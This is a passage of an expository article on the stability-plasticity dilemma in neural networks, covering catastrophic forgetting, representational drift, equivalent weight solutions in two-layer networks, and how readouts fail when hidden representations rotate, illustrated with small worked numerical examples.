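# Stability versus plasticity in learned neural representations: when rigid internal structure helps and when it hinders performance

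## What can stay fixed and what can change in a neural network

Any system that keeps learning, whether a brain or an artificial neural network, faces the stability-plasticity dilemma. It must change to learn something new, but it must also keep something the same to remember what it learned before. The requirement to keep something the same is vague, because a network can be described at several levels and can change completely at one level while staying the same at another.

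A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Simple units arranged in layers compute this function. An input such as a photograph sets the activity of the first layer. Each unit in the next layer multiplies the activities it receives by its weights, adds up the products and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The result is its own activity. Units between the input and the output are called hidden units, and the pattern of activity that an input produces across them is the network's representation of that input. A readout turns the representation into an output, such as the word "cat" or a number. The readout is the last layer of weights in most artificial networks, and may be another area in a brain. Experimenters can also build a readout by training a small classifier on the activity they record.

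Training means adjusting the weights. For each example, the training program compares the output with the correct answer, uses the gradient to work out which direction to move each weight to reduce the error, and moves all the weights a small step that way. This is called gradient descent. Most of the trouble with it arises because the same weights are used for every input, but only the current examples produce an error. Training on a new task can therefore shift weights that an old task depends on, with no error from the old task to correct the change.

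### Four things that can stay the same

The crudest way to check whether further training has changed a network is to measure the Euclidean distance between its weights before and after.

A second check compares the activity of single units in the old and new networks. Both networks are shown the same inputs, and the cosine or correlation is computed between a given unit's responses in one network and its responses in the other. Each network's responses form a table with one row per input and one column per unit, which *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) uses as the starting point for comparing networks in general.

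The third candidate is representational geometry, the distances or similarities between the representations of different inputs. An example is whether the network's activity for a cat is closer to its activity for a dog than to its activity for a truck. Multiplying the table of activities by its own transpose gives a square matrix with one entry for every pair of inputs and no record of which unit produced which activity. Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, lists the entries below the diagonal and compares the lists from two networks, or from one network at two times. The benchmark paper *ReSi* (2024) gives the number of these entries as N(N−1)/2 for N inputs, so 100 inputs give 4,950. The most common score in machine learning is centered kernel alignment, or CKA. After each unit's average activity is subtracted, linear CKA is the cosine between the two flattened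 matrices, as described in *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022). A score of 1 means that the geometry is identical apart from rotation and overall scale.

The last thing that can stay fixed or change is the network's output. Accuracy is the usual measure of whether it has changed, but counting the inputs on which two versions of a network disagree is stricter. Two versions that are each right 90% of the time can still disagree on a fifth of all inputs if they fail on different ones.

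A tiny network shows how much these measures can differ. Each of its two hidden units copies one of two input numbers. Three inputs produce the activities (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). The readout subtracts the second unit's activity from the first's, so the outputs are 1, −1 and 0.2. The two hidden units then swap places, along with their incoming and outgoing weights.

| Level | Measure | Result of the swap |
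|---|---|---|
| Weights | Euclidean distance, old to new | 3.46, though the old list of weights has a length of only 2 |
| Single-unit activity | Correlation of each unit's old and new responses | −0.90 |
| Representational geometry | Linear CKA | 1 |
| Output | Change in any answer | None |

By the first two measures the network has changed completely, but its users would not notice. Fixed weights guarantee the other three kinds of stability, at least for the same inputs and without noise, but no kind of stability lower in the table guarantees any kind above it. Stable geometry does not even guarantee stable output. If the hidden units swap responses while the readout stays fixed, all three answers have the wrong sign.

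Real networks allow much more internal change than swaps. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of similarity measures, describes work in which researchers altered the representations in several layers to produce chosen CKA scores, with little change in the networks' behaviour. The survey also found little research on how internal and behavioural measures relate. A low similarity score is therefore evidence of internal change, but only weak evidence about anything else, including behaviour.

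### Where the dilemma comes from

Grossberg (2013), in *Adaptive resonance theory*, dates the term "stability-plasticity dilemma" to his own 1980 paper. He traces the theory he built to address it to instabilities he had described in 1976, in networks that sort inputs into categories without a teacher. Carpenter and Grossberg (1986), in *Adaptive Resonance Theory*, describe two ways a category learner fails when working alone. It is either rigid and cannot form new categories for unfamiliar patterns, or unstable and endlessly recodes familiar ones. They added a second subsystem that detects a mismatch between the input and the first subsystem's expectation, then resets the first so that it can search for a better category or open a new one. They wanted to keep the learned "recognition code" stable. In present terms, that code is the representation itself, so their requirement is stricter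 than keeping the answers right.

Grossberg did not think that every system should preserve what it has learned. He considered the wholesale loss of old learning a good property in spatial and motor learning, because the settings an infant's brain uses to control its arm are wrong for an adult's arm.

For networks trained by gradient descent, the dilemma became a practical problem in 1989, when Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a network to add. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes the results. The network first trained on the 17 sums that involve a one, from 1+1 up to 9+1 and 1+9, until it got them all right. It then trained on the 17 sums that involve a two. Within one to five rounds of the new training, its accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20%. Five rounds later it was 1%, and by round 15 it was zero. By contrast, in an older experiment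 by Barnes and Underwood, people learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives ("dax" with "regal"), then learned new adjectives for the same syllables, and forgot the first list fairly gradually. In 1990, Roger Ratcliff reported that networks of various types and sizes could lose well-learned material as abruptly as McCloskey and Cohen's had. This abrupt loss became known as catastrophic forgetting, or catastrophic interference.

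French argued that the single shared set of weights that lets a network generalize to new examples also lets new learning overwrite old. Most early remedies made the representations of different inputs overlap less, for instance by letting only a few hidden units be active at once. This reduced forgetting but tended to make networks worse at generalizing and at telling inputs apart.

The first experiments on forgetting counted a pattern as forgotten if any output unit was off by more than 0.5. Hetherington and Seidenberg instead measured how long the network took to relearn the old material, and often found that networks giving no correct answers could relearn them very quickly. Much of the internal structure must therefore have survived. Later work found that some forgetting also damages this structure.

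French describes a similar contrast in rats. Rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8, then after 40 again learned the 40-second delay no faster the second time. Rats that had learned both delays together could later switch between them rapidly. The order of learning seems to have shaped what the animals stored, though French offers this only as a reasonable interpretation.

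For a long time, few people connected catastrophic forgetting with the opposite failure, entrenchment, which had its own literature. *The stability-plasticity dilemma* (Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin, 2013) treats them as two ends of a continuum. People handle words they learned early in life faster and more accurately than words they learned late. Similarly, simulated networks end up with fewer errors on the items that enter training first, even when every item has appeared equally often. One explanation involves the curve that converts a unit's summed input into its activity. The training step for a weight includes the slope of that curve as a factor, which for the standard S-shaped curve is a(1−a) when the unit's activity is a. The slope is 0.25 at an activity of 0.5 but only about 0.01 at 0.99, so a unit that early training has pushed close to its limit barely responds to correction, however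 wrong it is.

When Mermillod and a different set of coauthors added a constant of 0.1 to the slope, which removes the flat parts of the curve, the advantage for early items disappeared. It returned when they set the constant back to zero. An earlier study had found that the advantage survived the same change, so the mechanism may depend on the size of the training set. More tellingly, catastrophic forgetting also shrank considerably once a network's weights had become entrenched, so the same stiffness that hindered learning of late items protected early ones.

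### Forgetting, loss of plasticity and drift

The standard definition of forgetting is now a drop in performance on an old task caused by later learning, so it concerns only the network's outputs. In *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) define it as the average squared error of the current weights on all the tasks seen so far. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) adds the sensible restriction that a decline counts as a failure of stability only if the damaged ability is still useful. For example, it is not a failure of stability when an agent stops taking a road that has closed.

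Loss of plasticity is a decline in a network's ability to learn new tasks after long training. A slow network may still learn a task eventually, so the definition needs a limit on effort. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) therefore tests whether a model can still improve on a new target "under a fixed training budget". One way to test this is to record how well the model learns each task in a sequence, but that works only if the tasks are equally hard; otherwise a difficult task late in the sequence looks like a decline in the learner. The paper instead stops at chosen points, trains the current model on a held-out task, and measures how efficiently it adapts. In *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, Lucas and Precup (2026) use a different definition, which measures the information that flows from an agent's observations to its actions. This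 is closer to responsiveness than to learning.

Forgetting and the inability to learn can occur separately. McCloskey and Cohen's network lost its old sums because it learned new ones so readily. A network with frozen weights retains everything it has learned but cannot learn anything new.

Representational drift differs from both because it is not a failure. *Learning continually with representational drift* (van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a change in the representation of a task while performance on that task stays the same. The change must also be cumulative, so activity that fluctuates around a fixed average, because of shifts in attention or the randomness of individual synapses, counts as noise. When a network with no protection against forgetting trains on a new task, its representations of old inputs usually shift a great deal, but its old answers also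 become wrong, so the paper classifies this as forgetting. The idea of drift comes from recordings in animals, where the definition is harder to apply strictly because an animal's sensations and movements are never quite identical. In artificial networks, whether drift can happen depends on how the designer tries to prevent forgetting. Anchoring, which penalizes moving the weights away from their old values, works against drift, whereas replay, which mixes stored old examples into the new training, allows it.

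Training that changes only the readout can also cause forgetting, because the network can then give wrong answers even though every old representation in the hidden layer is intact.

### One example with two weights

A neural network can forget what it has learned even when it has not run out of capacity, as an example with just two weights shows.

A linear model multiplies each number in its input by a weight and adds up the results. For example, a model with weights (1, 0) outputs 1 for the input (1, 0), which is correct. It must now also output 0 for the input (1, 1), but it currently outputs 1.

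Gradient descent on the new example alone moves the weights along the direction of the new input and stops at the nearest point where the error is zero. For a single example, the rule that Evron and colleagues analyse comes to this:

new weights = old weights + (target − output) × input ÷ (squared length of input)

The target minus the output is −1 and the squared length of (1, 1) is 2, so each weight falls by 0.5. The new weights, (0.5, −0.5), produce an output of 0 for the new input, as required, but now produce 0.5 for the old input, half the correct answer.

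Yet the weights (1, −1) satisfy both requirements and can be reached simply. Only the part of a weight change that lies along the old input can alter the old output. Removing that part from the update direction turns (1, 1) into (0, 1). One step of (0, −1) along that line then corrects the new answer, and the old answer stays at 1 throughout because the step is at right angles to the old input.

The harmless update moves the weights farther than the damaging one, a distance of 1 compared with 0.71, so judging stability by the distance between weights would favor the wrong update. The harmless update keeps the model's response to the old input fixed, and the weights can move in any direction that leaves this response unchanged.

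The same reasoning holds for a full layer of a deep network. *Continuous Subspace Optimization for Continual Learning* (2025) proves that if every update is at right angles to a layer's old inputs, the total weight change multiplied by those inputs is zero, so the layer responds to them exactly as before. *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2019) applies the idea to the network's output instead, and blocks updates along the gradient directions that would change old predictions. A network with more weights than blocked directions always has some harmless direction left.

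However, an update that doesn't harm the old task may not help the new one. *TRGP* (2022) points out that the method doesn't hinder learning of the new task when the two tasks' inputs are at right angles, because it then permits the direction of steepest descent for the new task. When the inputs overlap, the restriction can hinder learning of the new task.

How much damage plain gradient descent does also depends on the angle between the tasks. Evron and colleagues proved that, for two tasks that some single set of weights can solve, training on the second is guaranteed not to harm the first, whatever the correct answers are, only if every angle between the tasks' inputs is 0 or 90 degrees. After one pass through both tasks, the harm peaks at 45 degrees, the angle between the two inputs in the example.

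Alternating between the two tasks repairs the damage. Retraining the model on the old input and then on the new one brings its answer to the old input to 0.75, and a second round brings it to 0.875. Each round halves the remaining gap as the weights approach (1, −1). This repair is not available in a long run of different tasks, each seen only once. Evron and colleagues constructed such sequences in which forgetting comes arbitrarily close to total, even though one set of weights solves every task.

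Training on both demands at once can also disrupt the old answer temporarily. If training starts again from (1, 0) and follows the gradient of the two squared errors together in very small steps, the old answer falls to about 0.73 before it climbs back to 1. This happens because only the new example has any error at the start, so it alone sets the direction. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven, 2023) found the same dip in a deep network trained on a sequence of five image-recognition tasks. Although the network received all the data from every task so far at each stage, its accuracy on the first task dropped sharply each time a new task arrived, then recovered. Other research suggests that paths exist between the old solution and the joint one along which old performance never suffers, which would mean that this "stability gap" comes from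 the path training takes. Hess and colleagues tried to find such a path by combining replay with a form of gradient projection, but saw no clear and consistent benefit in their preregistered experiments.

A network can also run out of capacity. If the two-weight model must also output 1 for the input (0, 1), no weights will work, because the first two requirements already fix the second weight at −1. *Stochastic consolidation of lifelong memory* also distinguishes limited capacity from the problems caused by learning in sequence. Its models of long-term memory receive more material than they can store, so they would lose some of it even if it all arrived at once. Deep learning researchers usually assume that the network could learn all the tasks together, and that the difficulty comes from learning them one after another.

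### What good performance might need

Some researchers doubt the dilemma itself. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026), a mathematical study of simple networks, argues that it "need not apply at the network level", because many different settings of the weights, and many different representations, produce the same function. This is right about what a network can do, but it does not settle what ordinary training will produce. In the two-weight model, training missed the weights that would have met both demands.

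The claim that good performance needs stable internal structure is really three claims, and they stand or fall separately.

The claim that stability directly improves performance on the current task is hard to defend. A network answers correctly if its current representation and readout fit each other, even if both were different last week. Stability could still matter indirectly, for example if one part of the system cannot adapt quickly enough when another part changes.

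To keep performing old tasks, a network must at least preserve its outputs for old inputs. Experiments are needed to determine whether a practical learner can do this while everything else in the network changes, or whether it must keep more of the network fixed to do so reliably.

Stability might help or hinder learning on future tasks. Keeping features that have proved useful may help the network learn the next task, but protecting them leaves it less freedom to change. Hess and colleagues note that strictly orthogonal updates leave each new task a smaller space to learn in than the last, so a method can score perfectly on old tasks while steadily reducing the network's room to learn new ones. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* therefore calls for measuring stability and plasticity together over time, and warns that stability "should not be confused with immutability".

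The word "rigid" is confusing because it has two meanings. In *FIRE* (2026), a paper on balancing stability and plasticity, a rigid model is one that resists new learning, which can only be observed by comparing the model at two or more moments. But people also call a representation rigid when its geometry is tightly constrained at a single moment, as when a classifier gives nearly the same internal pattern to every photograph of a cat. Either kind of rigidity can occur without the other. A hidden layer of frozen random weights never changes, but its geometry need not be tightly constrained. A classifier can also pull its classes into tight clusters during training while all its weights are still changing.

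## A two-layer network whose hidden layer can change while its output does not

Swapping two hidden units changes a network's weights and the activity of its single units, but its geometry and output survive. Lukas Braun, Erin Grant and Andrew Saxe worked out how much more than this can change. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, they describe every set of weights that solves a given task equally well, for a network simple enough to allow an exact answer. It has two layers of weights and no nonlinear function between them:

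output = W2 W1 x

The input x is a list of numbers. The matrix W1 holds the weights from the input to the hidden units, so W1x is the representation, and the matrix W2 is the readout. A single layer of weights could compute anything this network can, because the product W2W1 is one matrix. But this network has a hidden layer, and many different pairs of W1 and W2 have the same product.

One pair leads to others through any invertible matrix Q, meaning a matrix whose effect a second matrix, Q⁻¹, can undo. Replace W1 with QW1 and W2 with W2Q⁻¹, and the output becomes

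W2 Q⁻¹ Q W1 x = W2 W1 x

The two inserted matrices cancel, so the output stays the same for every input, including inputs outside the training data. But the hidden representation changes from W1x to QW1x. Its geometry stays the same if Q is a rotation, but changes if Q stretches or skews the hidden space.

The simplest way for a network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs to copy its input is for each hidden unit to copy one input number and each output to copy one hidden unit. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) then have representations at right angles, with a cosine of 0. If Q adds the second unit's activity to the first's, the input (1, 0) still produces (1, 0) in the hidden layer, but (0, 1) now produces (1, 1). The angle between the two representations shrinks to 45 degrees and their cosine rises to 0.71, so they are now fairly similar. The new readout subtracts the second unit's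 activity from the first's, which recovers (0, 1) and leaves every output unchanged.

The solution manifold is the set of all weight settings that give the same best output on the training data. These settings all have the same training error, so the interesting differences between them are in other properties. Thomas Laurent and James von Brecht proved earlier that a linear network has no local minima worse than the global minimum, provided the hidden layer is at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output layers.

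### Four kinds of solution

Inserting Q generates only part of the manifold, because training data usually do not fully determine the network's behavior. Braun, Grant and Saxe divide input directions into three groups: those that affect the correct answer, those that vary in the training data but do not affect it, and those that never occur in training. The corner pixels in a set of handwritten digits belong to the third group, because they are black in every image.

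A network's hidden layer can carry irrelevant input without affecting the output, as long as the readout cancels it. Suppose one hidden unit carries the useful signal plus some irrelevant input, and a second unit carries only that irrelevant input. A readout that subtracts the second from the first gives the right answer. In general, irrelevant input that reaches the part of the hidden space carrying the signal must also reach enough of the remaining space for the readout to cancel it. Weights from input directions that never occur in training can take any value, because they don't affect the output on the training data.

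The paper picks out four kinds of solution on this manifold. The "size" of a matrix in the table is the sum of its squared entries.

| Kind of solution | Quantity at its minimum, besides training error | Geometry of the training inputs |
|---|---|---|
| General | None | Almost free |
| Least-squares | Size of the product W2W1 | Almost free |
| Minimum representation-norm | Size of the hidden activity plus size of the readout | Fixed up to rotation or reflection |
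| Minimum weight-norm | Size of the weights in both layers | Fixed up to rotation or reflection |

All four are general solutions, and every minimum weight-norm solution is also a least-squares solution, but the four kinds do not form a single nested sequence. A least-squares solution gives zero output for any input direction that never occurred in training, whereas a minimum representation-norm solution may give any output there. The two minimum-norm kinds coincide when the inputs are whitened, meaning that their components are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

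To show how freely the hidden geometry can vary, Braun, Grant and Saxe trained networks on a small family tree of 16 items. Each item's input was a random list of numbers. Its target was a list of 31 ones and zeros recording which branches of the tree it belonged to, so a pea was alive, a plant and a vegetable but not an animal or a bird. They then found a solution in which the table of hidden activities, 16 units by 16 items, formed a picture of an elephant. The network still gave the correct outputs. The similarities between items in its hidden layer were highly structured, but that structure came from the picture and had nothing to do with the tree.

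In the minimum representation-norm solution to the same task, items close together in the tree had similar representations. This geometry depends only on the training data. When no input is a weighted sum of the others, the matrix of similarities between internal representations is the square root of the matrix of similarities between targets. The minimum weight-norm geometry reflects both the tree and the accidental similarities between the random inputs. The paper calls both geometries task-specific, and calls a geometry task-agnostic if it depends on the network's particular weights.

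The difference complicates comparing networks by their geometry. In one experiment, small networks wandered randomly among equivalent solutions for 100 steps, and the distances between their representations were then compared. The correlation between two wandering least-squares solutions rose and fell unpredictably, even when both networks computed the same function. Two solutions of the same minimum-norm kind gave a constant correlation, but a minimum representation-norm network and a minimum weight-norm network did not match perfectly even when their outputs did.

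Linear regression, a common way to compare models with brains, was misleading in a different way. Its accuracy in predicting one network's hidden activity from another's depended more on the kind of solution than on whether the networks computed the same function. Least-squares networks retain irrelevant input in the hidden layer, so they could predict the activity of networks that computed something else. A high score could mean only that the first network had kept most of its input information.

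### Noise and equivalent solutions

Trained networks and brains often have representations that reflect their tasks, which is odd if almost any geometry can produce the same output. One possible explanation is that some equivalent solutions tolerate noise better than others.

The smallest possible case has one input, one hidden unit and one output. The input is 1 and so is the target, so any two weights with a product of 1 are perfect. Two such pairs are (1, 1) and (4, 0.25). Now add an independent random error to each weight, e1 to the first and e2 to the second, each with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The output changes by

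(w1 + e1)(w2 + e2) − w1w2 = w1e2 + w2e1 + e1e2

When this change is squared and averaged, the cross terms vanish because the errors are independent and average zero. What remains is

expected squared error = 0.01 × (w1² + w2²) + 0.0001

This comes to about 0.020 for the weights (1, 1) and about 0.161, eight times as much, for (4, 0.25). Nearly all of the larger value comes from the error in the readout weight, because a hidden activity of 4 multiplies that error.

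Input noise increases the error of both solutions equally. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the expected squared error of each, because the product of the weights is 1 in both.

Braun, Grant and Saxe proved that the same contrast holds for the linear network in general. With input noise, the added error is proportional to the size of W2W1, so only least-squares solutions minimize it. These include solutions with almost any geometry, so robustness to input noise cannot explain why representations match tasks. With noise in the weights, the added error depends on the size of the hidden activity plus the size of the readout, if the noise in each layer is suitably scaled. Only minimum representation-norm solutions minimize this sum, and their geometry is task-specific. With both kinds of noise and whitened inputs, the best solutions are those that satisfy both minimum-norm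 conditions.

With the same weight noise as before, the simplest solution for the copying network has an expected squared error of about 0.040 per input, summed over the two outputs. The skewed solution, where the representations are 45 degrees apart, has an error of about 0.060 because its larger hidden activities and larger readout weights both amplify errors. Rotating the hidden space by any angle does not change the expected error, because a rotation changes neither the total squared activity nor the total squared weight. Under weight noise, the error therefore depends on the geometry of the representations but not on which units carry the activity.

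In practice, this matters more when the weights are noisier. The penalty shrinks with the square of the noise, so if the standard deviation in the one-unit network falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the gap between the two solutions drops from 0.14 to 0.0014. The sturdier solution is therefore an advantage for a brain, whose synapses fluctuate all the time, but much less of one for a digital network with exactly stored weights, at least when the network is not being trained.

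Minimizing generalization error, the error on data outside the training set, does not determine the hidden layer's geometry either. The output on new data depends only on the product W2W1, and inserting Q does not change it, so a network with elephant-shaped activities can generalize exactly as well as one with tidy activities. Braun, Grant and Saxe also looked for the solutions to one task that do best on a second set of data. These solutions still allow task-agnostic geometry, so performance on the second data set cannot be inferred from the hidden activity for the first task.

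This theorem concerns the lowest error that finished solutions can achieve on a second dataset, not how quickly a network learns. A representation that reflects the structure of one task might still help gradient descent learn the next.

### Elephants in a nonlinear network

Practical networks have nonlinear units, most often rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on their summed input if it is positive and output zero otherwise. Nobody has fully described the equivalent solutions of such a network, even one with two layers. Braun, Grant and Saxe instead tested whether the results for linear networks also held for some of the known solutions.

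They trained a network with 1,024 hidden ReLUs on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images, starting from small random weights. Training from small weights produced a task-specific geometry, in which images of the same digit had similar representations. They then adjusted the weights until the activities of the 1,024 hidden units for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants. They required the predicted class of every image in the training set to stay the same throughout, and it did.

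The elephant demonstration constrained only the network's predicted classes, and only on the training images. A classifier predicts the class with the highest score, so its scores can shift considerably without changing the prediction. For a stricter test, the researchers used transformations that leave the network's scores exactly unchanged, and found that these could also produce a task-agnostic geometry.

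They applied four such transformations to networks trained from eight random starts, then added noise. The first multiplied the weights coming into a hidden unit by a positive number and divided its outgoing weights by the same number, much like the move from (1, 1) to (4, 0.25). The second added hidden units with random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero. The third duplicated hidden units and halved the outgoing weights of both the originals and their copies. The fourth altered only weights from input directions absent from the training images.

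The results matched the linear theory closely. With noise in the input, only the altered weights from unused directions did harm, because the noise activated inputs that had always been silent. These altered weights had no effect when the noise was in the weights instead. The other three transformations all made weight noise more damaging. An added unit with an outgoing weight of zero is harmless until noise makes that weight nonzero, and then the unit's meaningless activity affects the output. Duplicated units were less affected than the others because the errors in the two copies partly average out. With almost no noise, none of the transformations increased the error on test images.

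These networks developed their task-specific geometry before anyone tested them with noise, so noise cannot be the only cause of it. The paper suggests that gradient descent tends to favor solutions with small weights, which also happen to be robust. It treats this as a bias of the training method that need not always hold, which seems right since the researchers easily built exceptions.

### Getting from one solution to another

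Braun, Grant and Saxe doubt that the stability-plasticity dilemma applies to whole networks, because a network's hidden layer can be rearranged without changing its output. But all points on an old task's solution manifold perform that task equally well, and moving along the manifold helps the network learn a new task only if some of those points also solve the new task.

The theorem about a second dataset shows where such points can be found. Once a linear network solves the old task exactly, its outputs are fixed for every input direction the old data used, so it can fit new data only by changing its outputs in the other directions. In the two-weight model that learned to output 1 for the input (1, 0), the second weight was free, so a solution existed that also gave 0 for (1, 1). If the new task had instead required an output of 3 for (2, 0), no solution would have existed, because a linear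 network that outputs 1 for (1, 0) must output 2 for (2, 0), however its hidden layer is arranged.

A network can make errors while moving from one perfect solution to another if its layers don't change together. In the one-unit network, suppose the first weight moves from 1 to 4 while the readout stays at 1. The output becomes 4 instead of 1, a squared error of 9. To remove the error with the first weight at 4, the readout has to fall to 0.25. Braun, Grant and Saxe saw the same problem in their random walks when they fitted the best linear decoder to the hidden layer at the start of a walk and then kept it fixed. The decoder's error rose quickly, although the networks' own outputs stayed the same because their readouts had changed along with their hidden layers. The researchers take this as evidence that activity in an animal's brain could drift without any change in its behavior, but whatever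 reads that activity downstream would have to change to match.

The output can change while the weights move between two settings that produce the same output. If both weights move steadily along a straight line from (1, 1) to (4, 0.25), the output rises from 1 to 1.56 at the halfway point, (2.5, 0.625), before returning to 1. To keep the output at 1 throughout, the readout has to be the reciprocal of the first weight at every moment. In a larger network, W2 must likewise always undo whatever Q has done to W1, which takes close coordination between the two layers.

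Ordinary gradient descent does not move from one solution to a better equivalent one. At (4, 0.25) the error is zero, so the gradient is zero and training stops, however fragile the solution is. Each weight's update is proportional to the other weight, so for very small steps the squares of the two weights change by equal amounts and w1² − w2² keeps its initial value. A network that starts with equal weights can therefore end at (1, 1) but never at (4, 0.25). Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, use the matrix version of this rule in an exact solution for how two-layer linear networks learn. If W2ᵀW2 − W1W1ᵀ equals a multiple of the identity matrix at the start, it keeps that value throughout training. They also found that later tasks can overwrite earlier ones whatever the relative scale of the two layers, even though these networks also have equivalent internal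 arrangements.

*Not all solutions are created equal* leaves this problem open by design, because its analysis does not assume any learning algorithm.

Some learning rules can change a network's hidden activity without changing its output. *Synaptic balancing* (Stock, Harvey and colleagues, 2021) describes one for recurrent networks, whose hidden units feed activity back to each other over time. The rule scales a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and its outgoing weights by the reciprocal, so the unit's activity becomes larger or smaller but its effect on everything else stays the same. With ReLUs or linear units, this exactly preserves the network's output over time for any input. The rule chooses the scaling factors to make the hidden activity less sensitive to noise. It needs no old training data, only information available at each connection and the units it joins. A network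 can therefore move along equivalent solutions without central coordination, but the rule only makes what the network already does more robust and does not teach it a second task.

Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2023), in *Keep Moving*, taught a network a second task without changing the old readout. A change ΔW1 in the hidden layer's weights doesn't affect any output, and so needs no correction, if it is at right angles to all the readout's weights, meaning W2ΔW1 = 0. The one-unit network has no such changes, but a network with more hidden units than outputs always does.

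Their network was linear, with 11 hidden units. It learned to classify the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, with a separate readout for each task. During the second task, the researchers froze the first readout and removed the part of each hidden-weight update that would have changed that readout's output. Accuracy on the first task stayed about as high as when they froze the hidden weights completely, and accuracy on the second was as good as when they trained those weights without restriction. When they also restricted the part of the updates that did not affect the first readout, the network became worse at learning the new digits and gained no stability.

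This result is a better reason to doubt the dilemma than the existence of equivalent solutions alone, because a practical rule preserved performance on the old task without measurably hurting the new one. The conditions were favorable, though. Separate readouts avoid conflict when the two tasks require different outputs for the same representation, but using the right readout requires identifying the task. Room for further tasks was also limited. A readout with five outputs can depend on at most five of the 11 directions in the hidden space, which left at least six for the second task. Two such readouts can depend on up to ten, so a third task might have only one direction in which to change the hidden layer freely.

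### What the robust solutions leave free

A penalty on large weights, much like weight noise, drives a network toward solutions with a fixed geometry. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023) studied a linear network with such a penalty as it kept training after it had finished learning. The network was trained to reproduce its input, using one randomly drawn example at a time. The penalty ruled out every Q that stretches or skews the hidden space, leaving only rotations and reflections.

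Random differences between examples kept changing the weights. The gradient corrected changes that moved the weights off the solution manifold, so the lengths of the representations and the angles between them fluctuated around fixed averages. It did not correct movements along the manifold, which accumulated into a slow random rotation of the whole hidden representation while the network continued to do its task. The gradient could correct errors because examples of the task kept arriving. A network that is now training on other data gets no such correction, so its old readout can stop matching its hidden layer.

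Rotation leaves the geometry intact but can change how single units respond. In the copying network, one hidden unit responds only to the input (1, 0) and the other only to (0, 1). After a rotation of 45 degrees, both units respond with equal strength to both inputs, though one of the four responses is negative. An experimenter recording a single unit would conclude that it was no longer specialized. But the angle between the two representations is still 90 degrees, and a readout rotated to match still gives the right answers.

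The same thing occurs in larger networks. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) examined recurrent networks trained on many cognitive tasks. Some of the networks showed no clusters of units devoted to particular tasks. But dividing the activity into subspaces, or sets of directions that cut across many units, revealed organization that measurements of single units had missed. There were strong double dissociations, in which one subspace mattered for one task but not another, and a second subspace mattered for the other task but not the first.

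Single units can still matter when the geometry is fixed. A ReLU sets each unit's negative values to zero, so a readout generally cannot undo a rotation applied before it. The transformations known to preserve a ReLU network's output exactly are swapping, rescaling, adding or duplicating units, a much smaller set than all rotations. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues added a clustering term to the training of MNIST networks to change how the hidden units were organized by function. Two measures of geometry, representational similarity analysis and CKA, showed no statistically significant change, but the networks differed significantly in their attribution patterns, which describe how much each part of an input contributes to an answer.

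## What happens to a fixed readout when the representation changes

When a network loses accuracy on an old task, its hidden layer may have lost the information the task needs, or it may still hold that information in a form the old readout can no longer use. Measuring accuracy doesn't distinguish these cases, because accuracy falls in both.

A readout can fail even when the representation loses no information, as a simple rotation shows. Suppose class A inputs produce the hidden activity (1, 0), class B inputs produce (0, 1), and the readout subtracts the second unit's activity from the first's. A positive score means A and a negative score means B. Further training then rotates the hidden space but leaves the readout unchanged.

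| Rotation | Score for A | Score for B | A's score minus B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 |
| 30° | 0.37 | −1.37 | 1.73 |
| 60° | −0.37 | −1.37 | 1.00 |
| 90° | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0 |
| 180° | −1.00 | 1.00 | −2.00 |

After a 30-degree rotation, the readout still classifies both A and B correctly. At 60 degrees it assigns both to B, but A still scores higher, so moving the threshold from 0 to −0.87 would fix the error. At 90 degrees the two scores are equal and no threshold can separate them, and at 180 degrees both classifications are wrong. A readout that rotated with the representations would classify both correctly at every angle. The gap between the scores equals the original gap times the cosine of the rotation angle, which is why small rotations do little harm.

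### How much of forgetting is misalignment

Anthes, Thorat and colleagues measured how much catastrophic forgetting comes from this kind of mismatch in *Diagnosing Catastrophe* (2023). They first trained a four-layer image network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They then trained it on ten tasks in turn, each with its own readout and ten classes from the CIFAR-100 collection.

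After each task, they trained new "diagnostic" readouts for all the tasks on the network's current hidden activity. If a new readout did worse on an old task than before, they counted the drop as true forgetting. They attributed the performance gap between the new readout and the original one to misalignment. To measure how much of the misalignment left the geometry intact, they used a Procrustes transformation, which rotates, shifts and uniformly scales one set of points to fit another as closely as possible. They fitted the current representations to those from just after the network learned the task, then gave the result to the original readout.

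Misalignment accounted for the largest part of the lost accuracy. The Procrustes transformation closed about half of the gap between the original and new readouts, so roughly half of the misalignment came from the geometry moving as a whole. The rest came from deformations that a new linear readout could still correct for. The trained linear readouts recovered all but a small part of the lost accuracy.

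Anthes and colleagues tested whether a new readout does well only because the network has learned general image features that suit any task. They also trained readouts for tasks the network had not yet learned. These worked fairly well, but accuracy jumped once the network trained on the task itself and stayed above the earlier level while the network learned later tasks, so the network had kept something specific to the old task. Anthes and colleagues suggest that methods against forgetting should concentrate on realigning the readout, because restricting the hidden layers could make new learning harder.

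### Old features under different training methods

The accuracy of a new readout reveals little about the finer structure of a representation. In *Lost or Hidden?*, Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026) examined that structure with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a pattern of activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. The researchers call these features concepts, and they often correspond to recognizable patterns, such as fur or red objects.

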